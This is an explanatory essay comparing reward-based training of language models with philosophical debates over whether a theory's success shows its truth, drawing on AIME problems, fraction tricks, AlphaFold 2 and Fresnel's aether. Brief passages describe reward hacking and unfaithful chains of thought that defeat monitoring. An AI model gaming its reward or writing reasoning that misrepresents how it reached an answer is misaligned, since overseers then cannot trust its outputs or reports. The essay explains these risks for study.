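# When task success in training fails to track truth in model outputs

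## What training rewards and the different things that can be true

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a way of training AI language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model attempts a task, and a rule or program checks the output, for example against a known answer, to compute a training signal called a verifiable reward. Training then makes attempts that pass the check more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, as long as there is a way to recognise the right result.

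A model trained this way may get more answers right because it is reasoning better, or because it has learned some other way to produce answers that pass. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over the similar question of whether a scientific theory's success is a reason to believe it is true.

This kind of training is now common practice. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, called it the "de facto new major stage" of building language models in a year-end review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes the company's reasoning models as "trained to reason through reinforcement learning". Mathematics and programming came first because answers there are easy to check. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for an article published by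 the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, found that AI companies had since moved into office work. In one task, the model must build a summary table in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. In another, it must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb. Some graders in this market are language models applying a scoring guide, so the results they grade are "verifiable" only in a loose sense.

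### One round of training

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so asking the same question twice usually produces two different solutions. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine the probabilities.

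The experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) used a problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y, both between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117.

The model first writes several complete solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek used sixteen per question when it trained a reasoning model this way (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Each solution contains a chain of thought, the text a model writes between the question and its final answer, followed by the answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program can find it. The program compares that answer with 117. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

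The training algorithm then compares each solution's score with the average of its group. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more probable and those in below-average solutions become less probable. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a group of four attempts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the two correct attempts more probable and the two wrong ones less probable. If all four had scored the same, none would have differed from the average, and the model would have learned nothing from that round.

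Only the slightly changed weights carry forward, and the updated model writes the next batch of solutions. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Over that run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over single attempts, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it began checking its own work and trying alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded neither habit directly.

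The training loop is a form of selection in a fairly literal sense. The model produces varied outputs and the check determines which become more common, so the loop can only favour what the model already writes now and then. Clay and colleagues showed this with a deliberately silly task that rewarded a model only for producing one particular line from a film. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

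### What the reward leaves out

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. The check for 117 is an outcome reward, and so was DeepSeek's main reward. The company wrote that it imposed no constraints on the reasoning process. DeepSeek also gave the model a format reward for enclosing its chain of thought between designated tags, but any text between the tags would have earned it.

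A process reward, by contrast, depends on the steps the model took to reach the answer. Clay and colleagues built one for the same AIME problem. A second language model read each solution and gave partial credit if it contained any of five components of the known correct solution.

A reward is verifiable if the score comes from a rule or program rather than a judge's opinion. It is an outcome reward if the score depends only on the final result. The two terms are easy to confuse because the most common rewards are both. If a language model grades only the final result, however, the reward is an outcome reward but, strictly speaking, not a verifiable one.

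DeepSeek did not grade the steps because it had found that neural networks trained as graders, whether of outcomes or of steps, were open to reward hacking in large training runs. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. A fixed program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit in this way, but as Verma points out, such a program may still be checking the wrong thing.

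The AIME problem illustrates how much a check on the answer misses. In a sound solution, the solver factors the equation into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, counts 67 pairs that make the first bracket zero and 51 that make the second zero, and subtracts 1 because (0, 0) is in both counts, which leaves 117. A solver who forgets only the subtraction writes 118 and scores 0, the same as one who writes gibberish. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the similar example of a correct proof with a single typo, which scores no higher than a complete fabrication. But a solver who fills a page with false algebra and then writes 117 scores 1, and training makes that whole page more probable, including the false algebra.

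Rewarding a correct answer can also reinforce the mistakes made on the way to it. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described a model that takes several wrong turns before it reaches the right answer. The update then raises the probability of every token in the attempt, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw," since a minute of work produces only one number to train on. Some of the noise should average out over thousands of rounds, because useless detours also appear in failed attempts, but how much is an empirical question.

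### Four things that can be true

When people say that a model got something right, they may have any of four things in mind.

The simplest thing that can be true is the final answer. There are 117 pairs, so "117" is true. Being true is still different from passing the check, since an answer key can contain a mistake and software tests can miss a bug. Here, a "wrongly accepted answer" means a wrong answer that passes the check.

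The written reasoning can also be sound, meaning that each step is valid and the steps together establish the answer. Soundness depends only on the text, so a mathematician could judge it without knowing who or what wrote it.

A model's written steps are faithful when they reflect what actually led the model to its answer. Reading the text alone cannot establish this, because the same words could accompany different computations. Faithful steps can still be unsound, just as a person can honestly report a bad argument.

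The last kind of truth is the accuracy of the model's internal picture of the world. A network's weights and internal activity can encode information about the subject of a question, such as how large a fraction is, how a thrown ball moves, or what a piece of code will do with a given input. That information may be accurate or inaccurate regardless of what the model writes.

An invalid method can produce a correct answer. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the correct value, but the rule is invalid because neither 6 is a factor that can be cancelled. The 6 in 16 stands for six units, and the 6 in 64 stands for six tens. Applied to 16/63, the same rule gives 1/3, although the true value is still close to 1/4. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) describes the trick as getting "the right answer by the wrong method".

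Simplifying a fraction by crossing out a digit that appears on both the top and the bottom, such as the 6s in 16/64, hardly ever gives the right answer. MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, lists the only four proper two-digit fractions for which it does: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Leaving out zeros, there are 360 proper two-digit fractions in which the last digit on the top matches the first digit on the bottom, so the trick works about once in ninety tries. Yet it would get full marks on a test made up of those four fractions. A solution with a correct final answer and unsound reasoning is usually called a false positive. People also accept false positives. In a classroom story from *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*, Haim Shapira used the same method to simplify 64/16 to 4 in front of his students, and a minute passed before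 one of them objected.

Now suppose that a language model gives 1/4 as its answer to 16/64. The trick with the 6s is a well-known curiosity, so the model might also have the answer from memory. At least four cases are possible:

| What the model writes | What led it to the answer | Sound? | Faithful? | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | Dividing top and bottom by 16 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
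| Divides top and bottom by 16 | Recalling the answer | Yes | No | 1 |
| Strikes out the 6s | Striking out the 6s | No | Yes | 1 |
| Strikes out the 6s | Recalling the answer | No | No | 1 |

What a model represents internally can also vary independently of what it writes. One model might encode the size of 16/64 accurately and still write the digit trick, because the trick was common in its training text. Another might write a correct division by imitating thousands of similar ones, without representing the size of a fraction at all.

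Which of the four matters depends on what the model is used for. Someone who needs one number for a spreadsheet only needs the answer to be correct. Someone who means to reuse an argument elsewhere needs it to be sound. OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and an unfaithful chain of thought is a serious problem for this monitoring even when every line is valid. What the model has encoded about the world matters to anyone who plans to use it in conditions unlike those of its training, since there may be no answer key for those conditions.

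### What success allows us to infer

More generally, if a process keeps whatever succeeds, what can we infer about the things it kept?

Training with outcome rewards selects for tendencies to write some things rather than others. Science arguably involves selection too, since scientists keep theories that predict well and drop those that predict badly. In science, doubts about whether success indicates truth mostly concern what theories assert about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. In a language model, they concern whatever lies behind the answer. This is harder to examine than a scientific theory, which is written down for anyone with scientific training to read, because a model's weights are a very long list of numbers and its chain of thought may or may not be a guide to them.

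Philosophers of science have long held three positions on the general question. Scientific realists treat success as evidence of truth, so they recommend belief in both the observable and the unobservable parts of the world that our best theories describe (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Realism*). Their critics hold that selection can produce success without truth, and they point to past theories that worked well but that scientists later abandoned as false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Realism and Theory Change in Science*). Instrumentalists hold that only reliable success matters. On their view, the bent space-time of modern physics can be an excellent tool for predicting where objects will be, whether or not space-time is really bent (textbook chapter, *Scientific Progress*).

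## The case that success is evidence of truth

Scientific realism is the view that our best theories are approximately true, even about things nobody can observe. The main argument for it starts from how well those theories predict. For example, physicists used quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism correctly to the ninth decimal place. Nobody has ever seen an electron, but if nothing like electrons existed, it would be very strange for calculations about them to be so accurate.

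The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that without realism the success of science would be a "cosmic coincidence". Hilary Putnam gave the argument its best-known wording in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Philosophers now call this the no-miracles argument.

Musgrave, one of the main defenders of the miracle argument, treats it in *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism* as an inference to the best explanation, a kind of reasoning people use every day. Someone who hears scratching in the wall at night and finds cheese missing infers that there is a mouse. Musgrave accepts that there may be no mouse. He claims only that it is reasonable to believe the best available explanation until something counts against it. An explanation must also do more than restate the evidence. Rain explains why the streets are wet, but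 "everything looks as if it had rained" does not. Likewise, Musgrave argues, a theory's truth explains why its predictions come out right, whereas "the world behaves as if the theory were true" only repeats that they do.

Musgrave thinks only a theory's novel successes are surprising enough to need explaining. He calls a fact novel for a theory when nobody used it to construct the theory. Suppose a scientist guesses that one quantity, P, depends linearly on another, Q. She measures P as 3 when Q is 0 and as 10 when Q is 1, then draws the line P = 7Q + 3 through the two points. The line fits both measurements perfectly because she used them to draw it. If she then sets Q to 5 and measures P as 38, the line's success is novel, because it correctly predicted a measurement she had not used to draw it.

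False theories can give correct predictions, and Musgrave explains some of these successes by a true part of the theory. In Ptolemy's astronomy the Earth stands still, yet the theory correctly gives the times when Mars appears to move backwards. In Copernicus's theory, Mars appears to do this because the Earth, which circles the sun once a year, overtakes it. Ptolemy had each outer planet turn on a small extra circle once a year, and so in effect put the Earth's motion into his theory without knowing it. Musgrave concludes that complete success is a reason to believe the whole theory, and partial success a reason to believe only the part responsible. Limiting the argument in this way makes it easier to defend, but it then supports much less, since few if any theories in history have been completely successful.

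### The base-rate fallacy

A "miracle" in this debate is a very improbable event, so the argument can be stated in terms of probability. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, puts it roughly this way: an approximately true theory is very likely to succeed, and a theory that is not approximately true is very unlikely to, so a theory that has succeeded is probably approximately true.

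Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the conclusion does not follow, and P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender made the same point in 2004. *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (Nyström, 2025) illustrates the mistake with a medical test. One person in a thousand has a disease. The test detects every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Among a thousand people, it will flag the one who is ill and about fifty who are not. Even with this good test, someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill.

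The figure that people forget is the base rate, which here is how common the disease is. For theories, the base rate is how common approximately true theories are. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where it comes in. With the upright bar meaning "given", and "false" meaning not even approximately true:

P(true | success) = P(success | true) × P(true) ÷ P(success)

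The no-miracles argument includes a high value for P(success | true) and a low one for P(success | false), but no value for P(true). Dyck supposes that true theories have a 95% chance of success, false ones have a 5% chance, and one theory in a thousand is true. A successful theory then has about a 1.9% chance of being true.

A realist could add the premise that true theories are fairly common, but anti-realists, the philosophers who reject the argument's conclusion, already deny this. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, concluded that there was no realistic hope of reviving the argument.

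The realist Stathis Psillos argues that people are sometimes right to ignore base rates. His main example is a psychology problem about a witness who says that the taxi in a night-time accident was blue. She identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the city's taxis are green, so the taxi was still more likely green than blue. Psillos points out that a witness who knows most taxis are green will be slow to call one blue, and deserves more trust when she does. Scientists may be similarly cautious about calling a theory true. Dyck replies that caution only reduces the error rate. If one theory in a thousand were true, and scientists let through every true theory and 1% of false ones, a successful theory would have only a 9% chance of being true.

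The word "fallacy" is also disputed. A conference abstract, *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), defends the argument on the ground that people neglect a base rate only when they have access to it, and nobody has access to this one. That may mean realists have not made a reasoning error, but they still don't know the base rate.

### Estimating the base rate from the success rate

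Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a version of the argument in which the number comes from how often theories in a field succeed. They agree that Howson's objection defeats any version that starts from a single successful theory.

They compare the two versions to a lottery with a million possible tickets. If all million were sold, somebody was bound to win, so the winner's one-in-a-million luck is no evidence of cheating. If only ten were sold and one of them won, cheating is a serious possibility. An observer who looks only at the winner cannot tell these situations apart. Similarly, whether one very successful theory is impressive or expected depends on how many theories scientists tried.

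Suppose that scientists in some field have tested 40 theories and 12 of them succeeded, a success rate of 0.3. Suppose also that a true theory succeeds with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.1. If all 40 were false, we would expect only about 4 successes. If all were true, we would expect 36. The mixture that gives 12 is 10 true theories, of which 9 succeed, and 30 false ones, of which 3 succeed. So the base rate is 10 out of 40, or 0.25. Of the 12 successful theories, 9 are true, so learning that a theory has succeeded raises its probability of being true from 0.25 to 0.75. The general formula for the base rate is:

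P(true) = [P(success) − P(success | false)] ÷ [P(success | true) − P(success | false)]

In this example, most of the field's theories fail, but the result still favours the realist. Dawid and Hartmann showed that a successful theory is more likely true than not whenever the field's success rate is more than twice that of false theories. This matters because realists had been reluctant to base their case on success rates, given how many theories fail.

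The result is very sensitive, however, to how often false theories succeed. The table keeps the overall success rate at 0.3 and the success rate of true theories at 0.9, and changes only that one assumption:

| Chance that a false theory succeeds | Implied share of true theories | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
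| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

We can't tell from the repair which row we are in. Nyström, who defends it, says it shows only that the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. An anti-realist can accept the arithmetic and still deny that false theories rarely succeed, for instance by pointing to successful theories that scientists later gave up.

The success rate is also hard to estimate. Doing so requires deciding what counts as a theory, a success and a field, and Magnus and Callender thought it impossible even to take a fair sample of all the theories scientists had considered. Dyck adds that the sample must not consist of the theories we now regard as our best, because we chose them largely for their success. It should include every theory scientists thought worth testing. But scientists weed out hopeless ideas before testing them, so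 the false theories that remain will succeed more often than false theories in general, which moves us down the table.

Florian Boge has questioned whether we can infer anything about a new theory from past success rates. He asks why, if some weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, we should expect the same of a new one about whom we know nothing. Nyström answers that this is ordinary statistical inference. If all we know about the forecaster is that she belongs to the group, the group's record is our best guide, and anyone who expects her to do worse should give a reason.

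Boge's other objection concerns theories that contradict one another. Suppose that a field's theories fall into ten equal camps and that at most one camp can be right. Then no more than a tenth of the theories are true. If 30% of all the theories succeed, false ones must succeed at least 23% of the time, even if true ones succeed 90% of the time. Nyström accepts this reasoning, but he takes it as a possible reason to doubt that false theories rarely succeed, not as a problem for the method of estimating success rates. That seems right, but a realist needs both a sound method and a low success rate among false theories.

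In *Bayesian “No Miracle Argument” and the Priors of Truth*, Mario Alai tries to fill the gap in another way. He argues that true hypotheses cannot be very rare among those scientists test, because scientists build them from observations and from instruments whose reliability they have checked. Galileo, for example, had people in Venice look through his telescope at a nearby town they already knew. Alai then considers Urbain Le Verrier, who in 1846 used Newton's theory and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet. Astronomers found Neptune within one degree of that position. Alai puts the probability of hitting so small a patch of sky by chance at about 0.00003. Even if only 2 in 100 tested hypotheses are true, the successful prediction raises the probability that this one was true to 0.998.

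The figure of 0.00003 is the chance that someone pointing at the sky at random would be right. Le Verrier assumed that the new planet would lie in roughly the same plane as the others, and anyone who made that assumption and guessed the rest would have been right about once in 180 tries. Putting 1/180 into Alai's calculation lowers the result from 0.998 to about 0.79. That is still substantial support, but the drop shows how much the result depends on how likely a reasonable but mistaken theorist was to be right. Alai himself says that the no-miracles argument is not decisive without a separate argument that the base rate is well above zero.

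Much of this also applies to a language model that has produced a correct answer, with sound reasoning in place of a true theory. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence of sound reasoning, since a model that guesses will be right half the time. An answer of 117 to the AIME problem is much better evidence, because a random guess would rarely hit it. The base rate of sound reasoning is also far easier to find than the base rate of true theories. Researchers can have mathematicians judge the reasoning in a thousand of a model's solutions, but nobody can judge all the theories in the history of physics.

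### AlphaFold 2 and the accuracy of what a network has learned

The philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel have extended the no-miracles argument to AI systems that make scientific predictions. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. At CASP14, a competition that compares predicted shapes with those measured in experiments, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

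AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from a database of known protein structures, without the pass-or-fail reward used to train reasoning models. But its training also kept whatever brought its outputs closer to the right answer, so the same question applies about why it succeeds.

The three philosophers argue that a system is likely to predict well if it accurately represents its subject, and unlikely to if it does not. Given a suitable rate of success among such systems, a successful one therefore probably represents its subject accurately. This is Dawid and Hartmann's argument with "accurately represents" in place of "is approximately true".

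They made that substitution because a trained network contains no sentences that could be true or false. They think the information in it can still be accurate or inaccurate, as a map can. A map contains hardly any sentences, yet it can show correctly that one town lies north of another.

It is less obvious that a network represents anything at all. Some philosophers hold that a model represents something only if people use it with that intention. A salt cellar, for example, stands for a car only while someone is using it to describe an accident. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel reply that leading theories of the mind already explain how brain states can be about things without anyone inside the head intending it. These theories are based on a state's causes, structure or function, all of which can apply to a network. They add that AlphaFold 2's success would be mysterious if nothing in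 it represented protein shapes. This last point is nearly circular, because the success is also the evidence that the representations are accurate.

Other philosophers of science require more of a representation. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) uses the term "scientific representation" for one that entitles us to draw conclusions about the thing represented. A network could contain accurate content and still be of little use in this sense if nobody can read that content.

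Another difference is that AlphaFold 2 contains no identifiable theory to which its success could be credited. The authors answer that no theory yields predictions on its own. Besides Newton's laws, Le Verrier needed observations, estimates of mass, a simplified model of the solar system and mathematical approximations. He also relied on the Titius–Bode law, a rule about the spacing of planets that is not even approximately true. The whole collection produced his successful prediction, and they think it makes just as much sense to ask whether everything a network uses to get from input to output is accurate overall. This reply is fair, but it weakens the conclusion, because a collection can be accurate overall and still contain a badly wrong part, as Le Verrier's did.

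The paper gives no numbers for its argument about AlphaFold 2. It suggests that the system would probably fail if it misrepresented proteins, for example by breaking the rules of geometry. But the system's designers built in some of those rules, including the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. That the system follows these rules is therefore partly due to its design, and is poor evidence of what training alone produces. The argument also needs a success rate for predictive AI systems in science, and Dyck's warning about samples applies here because the famous systems are the ones that succeeded.

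Realists want to know why a system with AlphaFold 2's weights predicts well. They think its training explains only how it came to have those weights, since a copy with the same weights but no training history would predict just as well. Anti-realists explain the success by selection, and it is disputed whether their explanation competes with the realist one or answers a different question.

The paper claims that the original no-miracles argument and the AI version are either both sound or both unsound, but it doesn't claim that the original is sound. It points out that an anti-realist could use this link against the original. Many people would hesitate to conclude, from good predictions alone, that a long list of numbers contains an accurate picture of proteins. An anti-realist could argue that if this inference is too quick, so is the inference from the success of physics to the existence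 of electrons.

### Quasi-representations

*Explaining AI's successes* (Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, 2026) offers a more cautious version, arguing that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", things inside a system that would count as representations if they were about something. A crack in a wall that happened to have exactly the shape of a coastline would be an example. It would not be a map, because it is not about the coast, but it would have everything else a map needs, and a sailor could steer by it. Unlike the crack, which matches the coast by luck, a network would have its match because of training. This version can leave open whether the match also makes the network's contents about anything.

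This version claims less, so it is easier to defend, and the authors say that even an anti-realist could accept it. But it also settles less, because an anti-realist can accept that something in a network matches the world well enough to produce good predictions without conceding much about the parts of the world that nobody can observe.

Their example is GraphCast, a weather forecasting model from Google DeepMind. In 2023 it beat the best operational forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). Conventional systems calculate forecasts from equations for how the atmosphere moves, but GraphCast had to learn from records of past weather how to predict tomorrow's weather from today's.

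Researchers can look inside GraphCast for the match that the argument predicts. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used tools that others had developed for studying language models and found interpretable physical features in GraphCast's internal activity. This is more direct evidence than a good forecast, but it does not establish that everything the model relies on corresponds to real weather.

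GraphCast's success also has limits. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared it and several other AI models with the leading European system, which is based on physics. The physics-based system was consistently better at forecasting record-breaking events. Musgrave, discussing partial success, points out that "all swans are white" is false but works for European birdwatchers, because all European swans are white. GraphCast's success is likewise a reason to think it has captured something accurate about the kinds of weather it forecasts well, but a much weaker reason to trust it on weather more extreme than any on record.

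## The case that selection yields success without truth

The no-miracles argument works only if false theories rarely succeed. Critics answer that the history of science is full of false theories that succeeded. Some add that this is unsurprising, because scientists discard unsuccessful theories and would end up with successful ones whether or not any were true.

Many past scientific theories were successful but false, so the success of present theories does not show that they are true. Philosophers now call this argument the pessimistic induction, but the worry behind it is older than the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that intellectuals in 1890s Paris argued over the "bankruptcy of science". Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that later generations would surely look on some of the science of his day much as his own looked on medieval scholasticism.

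### Laudan's argument

The best-known version comes from Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Putnam and other realists had presented realism as something like a scientific hypothesis, with the success of science as evidence. Laudan proposed to check that hypothesis against the historical record.

He began with reference. A theory's term refers if something in the world roughly fits it. "Electron" refers, but "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not. Realists need some link between reference and success, because a theory of genes, for example, could hardly be approximately true if nothing like genes existed.

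Theories whose terms refer to real things have often failed. In the 18th century, atomic theory did so badly that most chemists gave it up. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move failed for about thirty years, until geologists adopted a heavily modified version in the 1960s. Yet atoms exist and continents move. Laudan argues that such theories can fail because a theory can be right about what exists and wrong about most of what those things do. The history of atomic theory also counts against the weaker realist claim that such theories usually succeed, since people speculated about atoms for some 2,000 years before anyone produced a version that worked.

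Lyons (2003), in *Explaining the Success of a Scientific Theory*, goes further and argues that even a completely true theory would probably make false predictions. Scientists can derive predictions from a theory only by adding other assumptions, and one false assumption can spoil the result. He reasons that far more combinations of assumptions would spoil a prediction than leave it intact. His conclusion seems too strong, because scientists do not choose their assumptions at random and can often check them separately. But his argument does show that a prediction may fail because of a false added assumption rather than a false theory.

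Theories can also succeed when their central terms do not refer to anything real. Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, do not refer. One was the caloric theory, in which heat is an invisible fluid. Lavoisier, Laplace and others used it to explain how heat spreads and what it does in chemical reactions. Laudan guessed, without offering a count, that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer, one could find "half a dozen" successful theories whose terms do not.

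Realists sometimes reply that they only meant mature sciences. Laudan pointed out that several of his examples come from 19th-century mathematical physics, and Putnam himself had said that physics is mature if any science is. The problem remains even when a theory's terms refer. Between about 1920 and 1960, geologists had successful theories of the Earth's structure that denied any sideways movement of the continents. Continents exist, but it would be odd to call those theories approximately true.

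Laudan's last objection is that the no-miracles argument relies on the kind of inference its opponents doubt. They doubt that we can infer a theory's truth from its success, yet the realist asks them to accept realism because it successfully explains something. Someone who already trusts such inferences, as Musgrave does, may reasonably extend them to science as a whole, but the argument gives a doubter no new reason to trust them.

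Laudan thought that everyone would like realism to be true, but that nobody had yet given good enough reasons to believe it. He did not claim to have shown that it is impossible.

### Fresnel's aether

Laudan's hardest case for a realist is probably the theory of light that Augustin Fresnel developed in France in the 1810s and 1820s. Fresnel held that light is a wave. He supposed that light waves needed a medium, as sound waves need air, and that this medium was an invisible aether that filled all of space.

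Fresnel entered his wave theory of light in a prize competition of the French Academy of Sciences in 1818. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consisted of particles. He showed that Fresnel's theory implied something he considered absurd, that a small round disc should cast a shadow with a bright spot at its centre. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves that bend around the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. This was a novel success in Musgrave's sense, since nobody had used the spot to construct the theory, and Laudan considered it as clear a case of empirical success as any.

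Fresnel also worked out how much light a surface reflects. For light that strikes the surface head-on, the reflected share is

((n₁ − n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂))²

where n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials, which measure how much each one slows light down. With 1 for air and 1.5 for glass, the share is (0.5 ÷ 2.5)², or 4%. Physicists still use this equation.

But there is no aether. Fresnel's had to be stiff enough to carry light's sideways vibrations and yet let the planets pass through it freely. In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell described light as a wave in electric and magnetic fields, but he still believed in the aether and, according to Laudan, thought it better confirmed than any other theoretical entity. Physicists stopped supposing that the fields needed a medium only after Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905.

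In other cases a correct result came from errors that cancelled out. The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed impressive predictions that scientists seem to have derived from false hypotheses. One is Arnold Sommerfeld's 1916 formula for the fine structure of hydrogen, the very small splits in hydrogen's spectral lines. Sommerfeld pictured the electron as a tiny body moving along an elliptical orbit. He did not know about the electron's spin or the wave mechanics that later replaced orbits. Correcting only one of these omissions would have made his formula wrong. Paul Dirac's 1928 theory corrected both and gives the same energy levels. Something similar happens on a much smaller scale when a language model makes two mistakes that cancel and earns full reward for its answer.

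### What a list of false theories proves

The pessimistic induction can be read most simply as a forecast that most of today's successful theories are probably false, because most successful theories of the past were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys criticisms of this argument, many of which are about sampling. Laudan chose his examples because they had been successful and then abandoned, and all of them date from before the 20th century. Some, like the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, had far less evidence behind them than modern theories do.

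Moti Mizrahi collected 124 things that reference works and other sources call theories and drew 40 at random. About 72% of these are accepted today, 15% have been abandoned, and scientists still debate the rest. But the fact that a theory is accepted today does not show that it is true, since the aether would have been among the accepted theories in a sample drawn in 1850.

Ludwig Fahrbach argues that the abandoned theories on the pessimists' lists come from a small, early part of science. The amount of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so these theories date from the first 5% of all the work ever done. He finds hardly any comparably successful theory that scientists have accepted and then dropped in the last 50 to 80 years. The philosopher K. Brad Wray replies that someone could have made the same argument in 1890 or 1950 and been wrong both times. This is a good reply to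 an argument based only on numbers of papers, but it is less convincing against a particular theory with strong evidence of its own, such as general relativity, which has far better evidence than crystal spheres ever had.

Pessimists can also commit the base-rate fallacy. Peter Lewis pointed out that successful false theories may outnumber successful true ones just because false theories are so common. Suppose that one theory in 50 is true, that true theories always succeed and that 5% of false ones do. About 71% of successful theories will then be false. Success is still good evidence in this example, because it raises the probability that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. Under these assumptions we should expect a long list of successful false theories, although a realist who wants to believe our best theories needs a probability higher than 29%.

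In *On the Evolutionary Defense of Scientific Antirealism*, Park suggests that greater success might show that a theory is closer to the truth, even if no successful theory has been true. Similarly, if a hundred people in Los Angeles each take a step towards the White House, they all get nearer without arriving. But in *Comparative success and empirical progress without approximate truth*, Hricko argues that a theory can predict what its rival cannot without being even partly close to the truth.

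Laudan's list can also be read more modestly, as a challenge to the claim that only truth could explain success. The ratio of six to one hardly matters here, because Fresnel's theory is enough to show that a theory can make a startling correct prediction while being wrong about what light travels in. Mizrahi answers that a sign can be reliable without being infallible, just as flying is a good sign that an animal is a bird even though kiwis don't fly. This is fair, but it brings back the chance that a false theory succeeds, on which Dawid and Hartmann's calculation depended. The historical cases show that this chance is above zero, but not how large it is.

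### The selectionist explanation

If many successful theories are false, something other than truth must explain science's many successes. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen proposed selection as the explanation. He compared theories to mice that run from cats. A Darwinian can explain this behavior without assuming that the mouse correctly perceives the cat as an enemy, because species that failed to cope with their enemies have died out. Theories, van Fraassen wrote, are likewise born into "a jungle red in tooth and claw", and only the successful ones survive. The success of the theories we have would therefore be no miracle, whether or not their claims about unobservable things are true.

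Jarrett Leplin replied with an example from tennis. Wimbledon's rules explain why both finalists are excellent players, since anyone who played badly would have lost in an earlier round. But to explain what makes either finalist excellent, we would have to look at her serve, her speed or her years of practice. In the same way, selection explains why the theories that remain are successful, but we would still want to know what makes each one's predictions correct.

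Lyons notes that van Fraassen was the first to recognise this point, in a footnote to the original passage. Park separates the question of why we have successful theories at all from the question of why a particular one, such as the kinetic theory of heat, is successful. Answering the second question by saying that the kinetic theory survived gets the explanation backwards, because the theory survived as a result of its success.

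Wray, who has developed van Fraassen's idea furthest, accepts the distinction and says he is answering only the first question. He also thinks realists exaggerate what needs explaining. *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* (van der Merwe, 2023) quotes his remark that "scientists set their own standards of success". On Wray's view, a theory only has to do better than its available rivals by the standards of its time. Medieval astronomers, for instance, generally asked only that a theory put a planet in the right sign of the zodiac. Success is unsurprising if scientists set standards that some theory can meet.

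Van der Merwe objects that if scientists' interests and preferences ultimately determined which theories succeed, science would follow fashions as art does. Scientists' standards for choosing theories have been much more stable than that, and he credits this to the requirement that theories make claims we can test against the physical world. Wray's account also has trouble explaining successes that went beyond anyone's standards, such as the prediction of a bright spot in the middle of a shadow, which nobody had required of a theory.

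Another objection is that selection explains only past success. If scientists kept a theory because its past predictions came true, that does not explain why its next one should. Wray answers that we expect a species that has survived until now to keep surviving unless its environment changes or a new competitor arrives. But novel predictions often concern such a change of environment, and over long enough periods most species die out.

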